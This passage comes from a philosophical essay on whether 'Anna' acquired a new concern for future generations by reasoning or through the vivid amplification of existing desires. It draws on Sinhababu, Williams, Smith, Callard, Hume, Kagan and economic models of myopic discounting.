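Sinhababu adds a second viewer, Pinkerton, who pictures the workers' situation as vividly as Roberta does. Pinkerton dislikes working-class people and has a sadistic streak, so he leaves the film wanting a summer job with the management's anti-union thugs. The same facts and images moved the two viewers in opposite directions, which suggests that they came to the film with different motives. It doesn't show that those motives were desires, however. Sinhababu concedes in a footnote that his opponents may replace desire with whatever state they think does the motivating.

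Sinhababu's opponents can also say that Roberta's new belief that employers were wronging these people produced both her dismay and her wish to help. Sinhababu replies that his explanation is simpler. Everyone needs desires to explain hunger, thirst and lust, and if a desire can explain Roberta's case too, there is no need for a second kind of motivating state. This is persuasive in her case, mostly because aversion to other people's suffering is so common. She had presumably been upset by lesser suffering before she went to university.

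### Possible people

Because nobody suffers on an empty Earth, an aversion to suffering gives Anna no motive to prevent one. It might even give her a motive to welcome one, since it would also prevent any suffering in later generations. If Anna resembles Roberta, her older desire must have been something else, such as a desire that there be people who enjoy their lives.

Sinhababu distinguishes positive desires from aversions by the feelings that go with them, which suggests one way to look for such a desire. A positive desire brings delight when its object seems likely and disappointment when it doesn't, while an aversion brings anxiety when the unwanted thing seems likely and relief when the danger passes. So if Anna had a latent positive desire for happy lives, the thought of another billion habitable years should have pleased her, and the thought of losing them should have disappointed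 her. If she mostly feels dread of nuclear war and relief when a crisis ends, she may only be averse to everyone's dying, as she was before she read Parfit.

These feelings are hard to tell apart in practice. When Anna imagines empty cities, she may be sad about the last people who lived there, about music that nobody will play again, or for the lonely onlooker she can't help imagining, rather than disappointed that happy people failed to exist.

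Another difference is that Roberta's upbringing sheltered her from suffering, which explains why her desire stayed latent, whereas nothing has sheltered Anna from people's decisions not to have children. Some of her friends have stopped at one child, and if she is like most people, she felt no regret over the second child who would have been happy. A Humean could answer that her desire is very weak for each possible person and adds up only over billions of them. Such a desire would be too weak to notice when one couple decides against another child, but it could still make extinction the larger loss in Parfit's comparison. This may be true, but then the Humean has no sign of the desire from before the argument and is positing it mainly to preserve the theory.

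If Anna felt nothing at all, Sinhababu's theory predicts that she would have accepted her conclusion and carried on as before, unless it connected with some other desire of hers. Sinhababu thinks that moral beliefs usually begin in feelings, much as beliefs about colour begin in colour experience, and that the emotional dispositions behind these feelings contain desires. People can also reach moral beliefs through testimony or argument, as Anna did through steps about transitivity and Cain's wellbeing. But when someone has to rely on these because the feeling is absent, Sinhababu (2018), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, takes this as a sign that the desire is absent too, and expects no matching motivation.

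### Beliefs that produce desires

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel separates unmotivated desires, such as hunger, from motivated desires, which people reach by deliberating. A man who goes shopping today because he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow wants not to be hungry tomorrow. According to Nagel, we can say he has this desire simply because the thought of tomorrow's hunger motivated him to shop. Whenever a consideration motivates someone, it follows that she has the corresponding desire, but not that the desire helped to cause her action. On this view, Anna gave because she was moved by the thought of the lives that people could have, and that is why it is true that she wants those people to exist. Her giving need not have depended on any earlier desire.

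Nagel had a moral reason for wanting this result. If beliefs could motivate only with the help of desires, then your pain would give me a reason to help you only if I happened to care about you, and I could be callous without making any mistake.

In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden says he thinks the passage has been enormously influential and didn't deserve to be. Even if a description of what somebody did logically entails that they had a desire, the desire may still have helped cause the action. "The stone broke the window" entails that there was a stone, but the stone still caused the window to break. Pigden thinks Nagel has at most defeated one weak argument for the Humean view, without showing that the view is false. This seems right. Nagel describes a way Anna could have changed, but his description isn't evidence that people do change this way.

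One can also hold that a desire is part of the explanation of every action but deny that desires come before reason. *Desire, Judgment, and Reason* (2007) presents this as a position that Nagel outlined but did not adopt. Michael Smith's view in *The Moral Problem* (1994) fits this description. Smith thinks that people deliberate about what they care about by asking whether their desires form a coherent and unified set, in a process like reflective equilibrium. On his view, to believe that something is desirable is to believe that one would desire it if one were fully rational. A rational person who comes to believe this then acquires the desire "precisely because it is believed to be required for us to be rational" (Smith, quoted in Sinhababu's *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, 2008).

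Anna cares about children with malaria, about the child who will step on the hiker's broken glass in a thousand years, and about whether later generations live well or badly in the depletion case. She might decide that a more unified set of concerns would include people who will exist only if humanity survives, and begin to want their existence for its own sake. Her reasoning is about desires, but it has no desire among its premises, so the Desire-Belief Theory of Reasoning rules it out. Smith calls himself a Humean because he still thinks that every action needs a desire, but Sinhababu accuses him of "betraying Hume to the Kantians".

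Coherence is a weak guide in Anna's case, since she could also make her concerns more unified by caring less about the depletion case. Even if she is sure which change would be more coherent, a Humean will say that her new desire depends on an earlier desire to be coherent. Smith treats responding to such beliefs as part of being rational, not as a further desire. The two sides then agree about what happened in Anna's mind but disagree about whether her disposition to respond to these beliefs counts as a desire.

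Thomas Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) gives reasons an even larger role. For Scanlon, someone has a desire, in one important sense, if the thought of a thing keeps occurring to her in a favourable light. People often act without such a desire, for instance when they give a friend unwelcome news. They act because they see something as a reason. On this view, Anna needed no new desire before she moved her money. She saw the lives people could have as a reason to protect humanity, and she acted on it. If the thought of those lives later kept coming back to her in a favourable light, she would have the desire as well.

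Sinhababu replies that the bearer of bad news lacks a positive desire but has an aversion, perhaps to leaving the friend uninformed. He also thinks Scanlon gives judgement too much control. People who believe they should be finishing a book will sit refreshing Facebook, which is easier to explain if believing that something matters does not by itself motivate people much. Anna would be another example if, as suggested earlier, she wants to care about the distant future but on most days doesn't.

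Bagnoli (2018), in *Reflective Efficacy*, defends the Kantian side with the case of Al, who badly wants to use all the energy on his spaceship at once but knows that some of it has to last. The strength of his craving doesn't settle whether he should give in to it. Bagnoli argues that if people consist of competing desires, Al has no standpoint from which to ask that question. Sinhababu answers that Al may also want to do whatever is most important, and that two weaker desires can together outweigh a stronger one. Bagnoli's objection bears on whether Anna is right to let her new concern outweigh the old one, but it helps less in explaining where the new concern came from. Bagnoli also agrees that reasoning can't change some motivational states.

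Another objection may make the disagreement between the two sides less important. Sinhababu explains practical reasoning as a process in which a desire draws attention to a relevant belief and the two combine to produce a new desire. In *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, King (2018) compares this to explaining magnets by saying that they snap together whenever they get close enough. She also notes that Sinhababu admits he has no general account of what separates reasoning from other mental processes. If seeing a bus makes someone want a cookie, no reasoning has taken place, even though one mental state has caused another.

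Suppose people who become convinced that something is good often start to want it for its own sake within the hour. A Humean could keep the theory by saying that the belief caused the desire without any reasoning, but Anna would still have gained a final value by reading an argument. The remaining disagreement would be over whether she acquired the value for a reason or only as an effect of the argument. The distinction still matters because an insult or a head injury can also change what a person wants.

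### Deliberating from what one already cares about

Bernard Williams's position lies between these. In *Internal and external reasons* he asks what a person has reason to do, which is not quite the same as asking what causes her desires. He argues that she has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from her "subjective motivational set", which he calls S.

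Williams thinks that the simplest Humean picture, on which people deliberate only about causal means to what they want, is much too narrow. A person can also work out how to combine several aims, perhaps by pursuing one before another. She can decide which of two conflicting aims matters more to her, or settle what would count as an entertaining evening. Imagination can remove a desire, since someone may favour a development only until he pictures what it would be like, and it can also create new desires. So S, a person's set of motivations, changes as she deliberates.

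Besides desires in the ordinary sense, Williams includes in S dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, patterns of emotional reaction, loyalties to people, and projects. Anna may never have wanted there to be more people, but she may be glad when a baby is born and hate to see anything promising end early. These dispositions could lead her to want humanity to go on when she thinks about the billion years. That desire would be new, and it would not be a means to being glad about babies.

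A false belief can make someone think she has a reason to act when she has none. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic, although he thinks he does. Similarly, if the group Anna supports does nothing to prevent extinction, her concern for the future gives her no reason to fund it.

Williams is sceptical about reasons that don't depend on S at all. His example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his S would lead him to enlist. If he ever came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, family honour would by then motivate him. If he had reasoned his way there from something already in his S, he had a reason of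 the ordinary kind all along. Williams can't see how he could have reached the new motive rationally without starting from something in his S.

A reader with nothing in S that favours bringing new people into existence would be in Owen's position. On Williams's account, she would have no reason to care whether they come to exist, however well someone argued that their existence is good. But it is hard to be confident that anyone is such a reader, because S is so broad, and Williams leaves the role of imagination so open, that almost any new concern could count as one reached from old motives. His account shows how an argument can lead a person to a new final desire, but it is less useful for telling whether a particular person got hers that way.

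### Wanting to do what is right, whatever that is

The Humean theory requires an earlier desire, and this could also be a general wish to act rightly, which Anna may have had since childhood. In that case she doesn't have to feel anything for possible people, and her donations can change as soon as she changes her mind.

"Anna wants to do what is right" can mean two things. She may want to do particular things that are in fact right, such as helping a sick child, or she may want to do whatever turns out to be right. Philosophers call the second a desire to do what is right *de dicto*. Smith thinks this desire is not what motivates good people.

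*Smith on Moral Fetishism* (Lillehammer 1997) presents Smith's argument through the example of someone who has always voted for the libertarian party. A friend convinces her that she ought to vote for the social democrats. If she is a good and strong-willed person, she will then want to vote for them. People who think that moral beliefs have no motivational force of their own have to explain why her motivation follows her judgement so reliably. Smith thinks they can do so only by attributing to her a standing desire to do whatever is right. But then all her other moral concerns would derive from that desire. Similarly, a man who could save either his wife or a stranger would want his wife to live only because saving her was right. Smith calls this a fetish because he thinks good people care directly about their families and friends, about honesty, and about justice.

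Lillehammer points out that the man with the wife hasn't changed his values, so the example shows little about people who have. He imagines someone who always thought morality demands very little, but becomes convinced that he must give up everything he has, perhaps even his life. The man feels no direct enthusiasm for this, but does it because he wants to do what is right. It might be admirable if he later came to care about it directly, but nobody would call him a fetishist in the meantime. In another of Lillehammer's cases, a father reports his murderer son to the police, knowing that the son will be executed. It would be odd to insist that a good father must have an underived desire to send his son to his death.

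Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, adds that outside morality this kind of desire bothers no one. People who want to do whatever is good for their health are not fetishists about health. She also reports Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's reply that a good person's desire to be moral can be one of several underived concerns, so it needn't replace that person's love for their family.

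Smith's objection is even weaker in Anna's case. The wife has a complaint because she had reason to expect that her husband loved her. Anna has no relationship with people who may never exist, and she wrongs none of them if duty motivates her to give to protect the future. Perhaps she would be a warmer person if she cared about them directly, but duty is a reasonable first motive for someone who has only just changed her mind.

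Smith also makes a psychological complaint, which is harder to dismiss. To a utilitarian who has abandoned his theory, it seems that his motives changed because his values did. He would not say that he was following a general desire to be good all along. Anna likewise told her friends that her values had changed, not that she had learned what her duty was. She could be wrong, but there is a way to check. Suppose she read Frick and decided that there is no moral reason to create happy people, or to keep humanity going for their sake. If her concern for those people came entirely from wanting to do right, it should disappear at once. If she still minded that they might never exist, her concern would no longer depend on the belief that produced it.

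### How a derived concern becomes final

John Stuart Mill described this kind of independence in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He wanted to show that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so he had to explain why some people love virtue for its own sake. He compared virtue to money. Money is worth only what it will buy, and at first people want it only for that. But because they constantly associate it with getting what they want, many come to want money itself, and some want to have it more than they want to spend it. Mill says the same of power and fame. Likewise, people at first value virtue because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain, and through this association they can come to value it for itself. He thought it good that people come to love virtue this way, because that love benefits everyone, whereas a miser's love of money often makes him a nuisance to others.

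Mill adds that a person who loves virtue in this way desires it as a part of her happiness. Readers may doubt this claim, which his theory requires, but the process he describes doesn't depend on it. The process also doesn't conflict with Sinhababu's theory, because the miser came to desire coins for their own sake by association, not by reasoning that they were worth having.

Something similar could happen to Anna over several years. She gives to organisations that work on the long-term future, reads about it, and makes friends who care about it too. She finds each of these satisfying, and gradually she comes to want humanity to survive without first asking whether this is right. Bosco reports that Svavarsdóttir makes the same point about moral concerns in general, that a concern which began as derived from the desire to be moral can later work independently of it. But association can also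 produce a desire for the wrong object. Anna may come to love the organisation, her friends' company, or being a person who thinks about large questions for its own sake.

James Dreier, another philosopher whom Bosco discusses, suggests a more deliberate route. A good person may have a second-order desire, a desire to desire what is right. Dreier calls it "maieutic", from the Greek word for midwifery, because it produces other desires. Once they exist, those desires are final. On this account, Anna believes that happy lives are good, wants to be someone who wants them, and so comes to want them. Sinhababu's theory would require an extra step. Reasoning could lead Anna from wanting to have the desire only to wanting to do things that would bring it about, such as spending time with people who already have it. Whether she then acquired the desire would depend on how well those things worked.

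Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who are partway through acquiring a new value. Her main example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to value classical music, but can't yet hear what is good about it. If she were listening only to get a grade or impress somebody, she would have no reason to go on once she had done so. But she thinks there is more in the music than she can now appreciate, and that her present reasons for listening are not good enough. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value the student will grasp properly only later.

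Callard offers this as a way out of a dilemma that also applies to Anna. If a new value follows from a person's old values, it doesn't seem new, and if it doesn't follow from them, she seems to have no reason to acquire it. Callard answers that an aspirant does act for a reason, which is the value she is moving towards and so far understands only in part. On this account, Anna's days of indifference are what one would expect from someone who is still learning to care, and need not show that she is insincere or irrational.

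A Humean can describe the student differently, as someone who has a faint liking for the music and a strong desire to like it more, and who chooses means accordingly. This fits most of what she does. It fits less well with her sense that she may have been wrong about what the music would give her, since someone who only wanted to like the music would accept any method that worked, including a pill. If Anna refused a pill that would make her care about possible people because she wanted to see for herself whether their existence is worth caring about, she would be more like Callard's student.

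Anna might also fail however hard she tries. Teachers and other listeners can tell the student when she has missed something in a symphony, and after a few years she can hear it for herself. But Anna will never meet the people she is trying to care about, and although other donors can encourage her, some of them may be aspirants too.

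## How vivid imagining changes the force of a concern

Anna may already care about people in the distant future as much as she ever will. On her indifferent days, she may just not picture them vividly enough for the concern to move her. If so, Parfit's image of history as a single day gave an old concern more force without adding to what she values.

### Near and distant things

Hume, in *Of contiguity and distance in space and time*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), tried to explain why distant things move people so little. We are always present to ourselves, and we conceive of whatever is near us with a similar "force and vivacity". To think about something distant, we have to pass in thought through what lies between, but what we sense around us keeps bringing our attention back to where we are, so we have to start again. These interruptions make the idea fainter,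 and a fainter idea has less effect on the passions and the will. In Hume's examples, a man ignores talk of his condition in thirty years but listens to talk of tomorrow, and people mind a broken mirror at home more than a house on fire hundreds of miles away.

Hume thought that distance in time weakens ideas much more than distance in space. A merchant who trades with the West Indies worries about events in Jamaica, but few people worry about accidents in the remote future. Hume reasoned that the parts of space exist together and we can take in many of them at once, while each moment replaces the one before it. He also thought that the past fades faster than the future, because our thoughts run forwards with time and we imagine the future as coming towards us. That may help Anna a little when she thinks about her descendants rather than her ancestors, though she can't get news from the year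 3000 as the merchant can from Jamaica.

Hume called a passion violent when it agitates us and calm when it doesn't, and he thought that bringing its object nearer could turn a calm passion into a violent one. A calm passion can still be strong. When someone keeps a difficult resolution with a temptation in front of her, her calm passion is stronger than her violent one. Anna's lack of feeling on an ordinary day is therefore weak evidence about how much she cares.

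### Strength and force

Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, uses Hume's idea to answer an objection from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Her example is Howard, who is in his thirties and needs a course of injections now to live past fifty. He refuses because injections horrify him. He has made no mistake about the facts, and he agrees that a long life is worth more than avoiding the needles. Korsgaard is objecting to Humeans who believe both that people do whatever they expect to satisfy their desires best and that doing so is rational. If both views are true, Howard is rational, and so is everybody else all the time.

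Sinhababu answers that we should measure desires differently for the two views. What Howard does depends on how strongly each desire motivates him when he acts, while what is rational for him to do depends on the standing strength of his desires. Howard pictures the needle clearly because it is close, and pictures being a happy sixty-year-old only dimly, so his weaker desire to avoid the needle motivates him more than his stronger desire for that future.

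This requires desires to have a strength that doesn't vary with what a person is picturing. Sinhababu points out that we already talk this way. We might say that a sleeping man wants to quit smoking more than he wants to smoke. He would light a cigarette in a smoky bar, but he knows this, so he stays out of bars, which is a sign that his desire to quit is stronger.

In his later book *Humean Nature* (2017), Sinhababu calls the principle Amplification by Vividness. The effects of a desire increase in proportion to how vividly someone perceives or imagines things she associates with its object, but the strength of the desire does not change.

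Suppose, for simplicity, that the force of a concern is its strength multiplied by how vividly the person pictures its object, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that every action is equally likely to succeed. Anna has a concern of strength 5 for something in front of her, which she pictures at full vividness, and a concern of strength 20 for people in the distant future.

| Vividness of the future concern | Force of the present concern | Force of the future concern |
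|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 8 |

At 0.1 she acts for the present, although she cares four times as much about the future. At 0.4 she acts for the future. Her friends would think her priorities had changed, but the strength of each concern is the same.

If the strength of Anna's concern about the future is 0, its force is 0 at every level of vividness. In Sinhababu's example, information about how to meet old friends would move him, information about how to get chewing gum would move him less, and information about how to get Styrofoam wouldn't move him at all. Presumably a vivid photograph of Styrofoam wouldn't either. So amplification cannot give Anna a concern that she lacks. A vivid experience might still produce one in some other way, as living through a war can, but then the strength of her concern would have changed and she would have a new final value.

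The multiplication leaves out part of Sinhababu's own account. In his reply to critics, Sinhababu starts from a baseline, which is the strength of the desire when the person has no vivid picture of its object. He adds the amplification to this baseline and then multiplies by the person's estimate of her chance of success. He gives no formula for the amplification. If it is proportional to both strength and vividness, the force is

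p · s · (1 + kv),

where s is the baseline strength, v the vividness, p the chance of success, and k a number that fixes how much vividness matters. Take k = 6 and leave out p, since it is the same for both concerns. At the original levels of vividness, the present concern has a force of 5 × 7 = 35 and the future concern 20 × 1.6 = 32, so the present wins narrowly. When the vividness of the future concern rises to 0.4, its force is 68. A strength of 0 still gives 0.

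The two formulas give different results when Anna isn't picturing anything vividly. On the simple one, neither concern has any force. On Sinhababu's, a faint picture never takes a concern below its baseline, and distant concerns are outweighed only because nearby ones get stronger. If Anna sets up her donations for the year in January, with no photographs or appeals in front of her, her concern for the future has a force of 20 and her nearby concern a force of 5, so she gives to the future. Decisions that people make calmly and in advance, like the smoker's decision to stay out of bars, are therefore among the best evidence of what they care about most.

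A person's belief about the chance of success can matter more than how vividly they imagine the outcome. If Anna thinks her gift is a hundred times less likely to prevent extinction than to meet the need in front of her, the force of her concern for the future is divided by a hundred. On the simple formula, that force would be 0.2 at full vividness, compared with 5 for the nearby concern.

Sinhababu's principle also covers pictures of things that a person merely associates with what she wants, and one picture may be associated with several desires. A film of ruined cities could amplify Anna's wish that happy people go on being born, but it could equally amplify her fear of dying or her attachment to the places in the film. If her donations rise after she sees it, the increase doesn't show which of these concerns was responsible.

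Anna's feelings during the film are not much help either. Sinhababu discusses the Skywalk, a glass platform over the Grand Canyon. The drop terrifies visitors, but they know the platform is safe and step onto it anyway. He concludes that vividness affects what people feel more than what they do. Anna could weep over the end of humanity and still not change her donations.

Vividness can also mislead. On Sinhababu's account, Howard goes wrong because he pictures one side of his choice more vividly than the other. Before she read Parfit, Anna may have been in Howard's position, with clear pictures of sick children and hardly any of later centuries. A year of reading books about the far future could reverse this. If she then moved money away from the children because she had stopped looking at photographs of them, but in fact still cared about them more, she would be acting against her own stronger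 concern.

### Whether strength is separate from effects

Miyazono (2018), in *Vivid Representations and Their Effects*, is sympathetic to this approach but asks whether the strength of a desire can be separated from its effects. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define mental states by their causal roles, including their effects. On that view, a strong desire is presumably one that has strong effects. If a vivid picture increased the effects of Anna's concern, it would therefore make the concern stronger, and no separate kind of strength would stay the same.

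Sinhababu answers that the strength of a desire is a disposition. Usain Bolt is faster than the philosopher Jerry Fodor even while Bolt is asleep and Fodor is out walking, because sleep only temporarily hides Bolt's speed. Miyazono finds the comparison less convincing for desires, which seem to come and go. He strongly desires good beer, but after three or four pints the desire is weaker, and for the time being he doesn't want any more. It would be odd to insist that he wants it as much as ever and that the earlier pints are hiding this.

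In reply, Sinhababu accepts two levels of strength, baseline and amplified, and says that a functionalist can define both. The inputs are the baseline and the vivid picture, and the output is a temporary amplification. He uses the amplified level to predict what people do and the baseline to judge whether it is rational.

This shows that the distinction is consistent with functionalism. It doesn't settle which level to call "strength", but the name matters much less than whether people have a stable baseline that predicts their behaviour across situations. In the smoker's case, they seem to. Beer may be different because drinking satisfies the desire, at least for the evening, whereas looking away from a picture of the future doesn't satisfy Anna's.

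If Anna says that her values have changed while Parfit's image is fresh in her mind, she could be right that she cares more about the future now but wrong that her baseline concern has risen. Time would help to distinguish a temporary amplification from a higher baseline. If after two years she never thinks about the image and her donations have drifted back to the disease charities, the book probably amplified an existing concern for a while. If she still chooses the future when she reviews her giving without the image in mind, the baseline has probably risen, or the image showed her something she still believes. The test fails if she renews the image every month by reading and talking about it with friends, because an amplification that never fades looks the same as a stronger concern.

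Nobody in this debate has a precise account of what vividness is. Miyazono considers whether it is what separates seeing from imagining, whether it has to do with the senses, and whether it depends on how particular the thing is. The last idea comes from Hume's use of a story about ancient Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greek states, and the Athenians had him explain it to Aristides alone. Aristides reported that nothing would be more useful to Athens, or more unjust, and the people rejected it unanimously. Hume thought they found it easy to refuse because "useful" is so general that it gave their imaginations nothing to work on. ("Unjust" is just as general, so perhaps they simply cared about justice.)

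Sinhababu likes the suggestion that particular things are easier to imagine vividly. He can vividly imagine the taste of Guinness or his mother's face, but not taste or faces in general. He adds that attention makes any picture more vivid, and that people exercise willpower partly by turning their attention from the temptation to the goal. Anna's concern for "the long-term future of humanity" is at least as general as a concern for Athenian advantage. She can make it particular by imagining someone who lives in that future, but she has to invent that person because she has no facts about anyone who will be alive in a thousand years.

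### Patient people with poor forecasts

Howard knows what will happen to him but isn't moved by it. Other people neglect the future because they misjudge it. The economist Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so that we see future pleasures as smaller than they are. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson 2022) shows how someone who values the future as much as the present could behave as if she discounted it, only because her forecasts are noisy.

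In their model, an event t periods from now has a true value u. The agent can't observe u, so she simulates the event in her mind and gets a signal

s = u + ε,

where ε is an error that averages zero. The further away the event is, the harder it is to simulate, and in the main version the variance of the error grows in proportion to t. She also knows what events of this kind are usually like: on average they are worth μ, with variance σᵤ². A sensible person who has an unreliable signal and some background knowledge will combine them, and the best estimate is

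μ + D(t) · (s − μ), where D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt).

Here α is the variance of the error for an event one period away, divided by σᵤ². D is close to 1 when her signals are accurate, so she relies on them, and close to 0 when they are noisy, so she relies on the average instead.

Suppose μ is 0, so that events of this kind are as often good as bad. Her estimate of an event's value is then, on average, D(t) times the true value, so to an observer she would seem to discount the future. Gabaix and Laibson use α = 0.1 in an illustration. If a period is a year, D is 1/3 at 20 years and 1/21 at 200 years. A benefit worth 100 would seem worth about 33 if it were 20 years away and just under 5 if it were 200 years away, even to someone who thinks its date makes no difference to its value.

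The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. Someone who discounted at a constant yearly rate and also gave a weight of 1/3 at 20 years would give a weight of only 1/59,049 at 200 years. Poor foresight of this kind therefore leaves the far future with more weight than ordinary discounting does, but it still shrinks the estimated value of a long future enormously. If every year for the next billion years were equally good, a patient person who estimated each year's value in this way would value them all together as if they were about 184 years.

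In terms of Parfit's comparison, Anna's w could be well above zero while she greatly underestimated F, the number of future lives. But she could also skip the simulations, because Parfit gives the length of time as a number, and she can multiply by it without picturing any of the years. If this is how the passage changed her mind, it corrected a belief without changing her values.

When μ is not 0, distant events look more like average events of their kind, which doesn't always make them look smaller. If μ = 1 and a bad event has a true value of −1, the average estimate at 10 years is 0. At 20 years it is about 0.33, so the bad event looks mildly good. Gabaix and Laibson's example of a costly mistake is a driver who sees a pothole far ahead. Most potholes are small, with an average cost of 1, but this one will cost her 4. Because her view is very noisy, she estimates the cost at 1.3 on average,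 so she doesn't swerve, even though swerving would have cost only 2. People may underestimate how bad human extinction would be in the same way, because their sense of how bad disasters are comes from disasters that left survivors.

The smoker avoids bars because he expects to act against his own stronger desire there. Gabaix and Laibson's agent, whose forecasts are noisy, never wants to restrict her future choices, because she expects to know more later. If Anna signs a binding pledge because she knows her concern for the future will fade once she puts the book down, Sinhababu's account fits her better. If she would rather keep her options open until she has learned more, poor foresight may be the whole problem.

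Gabaix and Laibson cite some evidence that seeming impatience can depend on how well an animal understands its choice. In an abstract computer task, monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second. The same monkeys discounted very little when the experimenters presented a similar problem as foraging. Their basic attitude to time can hardly have changed between the two tasks. But Gabaix and Laibson also say that poor foresight exists alongside genuine discounting and other causes of impatience. They assume that the agent in their model is patient, so the model can't show that Anna was.

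Vivid imagining also can't turn neutrality into concern. If Anna's w is zero, a clearer view of how happy people will be in the year 3000 won't raise it.

### Spending effort on imagining the future

In *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference* (1997), Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan treat the ability to imagine the future as something that people can buy. Becker had argued with Stigler that tastes are stable, but here he lets the weight that people put on the future depend on what they do. A person spends time or money, S, on making future pleasures seem less remote, for example by visiting elderly relatives in order to appreciate what she will need in old age. The more she spends, the higher the weight β(S) that she gives to later wellbeing, though each extra hour adds less than the one before. With only two periods, she chooses S and her consumption to maximize

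u(c₀) + β(S) · u(c₁),

and whatever she spends on S is no longer available for consumption.

The benefit of a little more S is the increase in β multiplied by u(c₁), her wellbeing in the later period. She therefore benefits more from imagining the future if it will be good. Becker and Mulligan use this to argue that wealth makes people patient, as well as patience making people wealthy, since rich people have more to look forward to.

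Gabaix and Laibson's agent improves her estimate of an event but gives it the same weight as before. In Becker and Mulligan's model, the weight itself rises, so if that weight is part of the agent's values, her values have changed. She judges the investment by the weight she will have after making it. She is a little like Callard's student, who takes a class because of a value she does not yet fully have, but Becker and Mulligan's agent knows in advance exactly how much she will come to care.

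Their agent is thinking about her own later consumption. She has a reason to visit her grandmother because she will be old herself one day. Anna won't be alive in the year 3000, so picturing it brings her no such benefit. She would need to care already about the people living then, or want to, before the effort seemed worthwhile. This may partly explain why so few people make the effort, and why those who do are unlikely to be typical.

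### Vivid beliefs about other people

Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* (1989) applies the idea of vividness to everybody's interests. Kagan (1991), in *Précis of The limits of morality*, describes the book as an attack on the common beliefs that morality limits the sacrifices it requires of us and that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good overall. People sometimes defend the first belief by saying that humans could never be moved to give up so much for strangers.

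Kagan answers by distinguishing pale beliefs from vivid ones. Most of us have only a pale belief that strangers suffer as we do. We would assent to it if asked, but it has little hold on us. Moral Apologetics' *Summary of Chapter 4 of John Hare's The Moral Gap* gives a strong form of Kagan's claim, that if all our beliefs were vivid, especially those about other people's interests, we would tend to act as impartial utilitarian morality requires. Hare thinks this exaggerates human powers in order to close the gap between what morality demands and what people can do.

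Amplification gives Kagan only partial support. Suppose a mother's concern for her daughter has strength 100 and her concern for a stranger's child has strength 1. She pictures her daughter at full vividness and the stranger's child at 0.01, so on the simple formula the forces are 100 and 0.01. If she pictured both children at full vividness, the forces would be 100 and 1. The stranger's child would then move her a hundred times as much as before, and she would probably give away a good deal more. But she would still favour her daughter by a hundred to one, because equal vividness doesn't change the partiality already in the strengths of her concerns. More vivid imagining would also make someone like Pinkerton, who enjoys other people's suffering, more dangerous.

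Kagan therefore needs vividness to change the strengths as well. A supporter might point to prudence. Someone who grasps what his old age will be like may come to care about it almost as much as he cares about next week, and perhaps fully grasping a stranger's life would have the same effect. But he has a connection with his future self that he doesn't have with the stranger. At least some of the mother's partiality also looks like love for her daughter rather than a failure to picture anyone else, and few parents would expect that partiality to disappear if they understood strangers better.

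Kagan's condition is also probably impossible to meet. If attention makes pictures vivid, and people can attend to only a few things at a time, then picturing one person's interests more vividly usually means picturing another's less vividly. Kagan could reply that he is describing what would happen if we had better minds. That might still be relevant to what people ought to do, but we would learn less from it about what someone like Anna can do.

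Kagan's claim is also harder to apply to possible people, because it concerns beliefs about people's interests, and people who never exist have none, at least on views like Frick's. If Anna had vivid beliefs about all the interests of everyone who will ever live, she might be ready to make great sacrifices for them and still not know whether it would be better for more people to exist.

### Numbers that nobody can picture

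Descartes noticed that he understood a figure with a thousand sides as well as he understood a triangle, but he could picture the triangle's three lines and couldn't picture the thousand sides. Miyazono quotes the passage because it shows that a thing can be perfectly particular and still impossible to imagine vividly. Descartes adds that any confused image he does form would serve equally well for a figure with ten thousand sides.

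Something similar may happen when people think about large numbers of lives. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, meaning that people value something at about the same amount however much of it there is. Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues suggested that the respondents pictured a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and answered according to how they felt about that picture.

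Limited incomes can explain why the third group didn't offer a hundred times as much as the first for a hundred times as many birds, but they can't easily explain an increase of only 10%. Each group also saw only one number, and people usually respond more to numbers when they can compare them. The economist Richard Carson, who defends this kind of survey, has collected many other surveys in which people did offer more for larger amounts. The bird survey is probably an extreme case of a common tendency to respond too little to size.

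In *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome compares intuitions about population to the skills of early bridge builders, who could judge a log by eye because they had long experience of wood and stone. When engineers began to span wide rivers with steel, their intuitions failed and they had to calculate. The cables of a suspension bridge still look too thin to most people. Broome thinks even excellent philosophers have no intuitive grasp of tens of billions of people, so they should rely on theory for such numbers.

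Michael Huemer makes a related argument in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), a paper that accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. He argues that above a certain size, large numbers feel much the same. A reader who compares a large population of excellent lives with a far larger population of lives barely worth living will notice the difference in quality but miss most of the difference in number. So even if the total view were true, the second population would seem worse than it is.

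That explanation works less well when the numbers are small. Ten people at a wellbeing of 100 have a total of 1,000, and 2,000 people at a wellbeing of 1 have a total of 2,000, so the second population is better on the total view. Most readers have seen a crowd of 2,000. If somebody still thinks the ten excellent lives are better, an inability to imagine billions can't be the reason. Huemer has other explanations, such as the common failure to add up small benefits, but he would need one that applies to populations this small.

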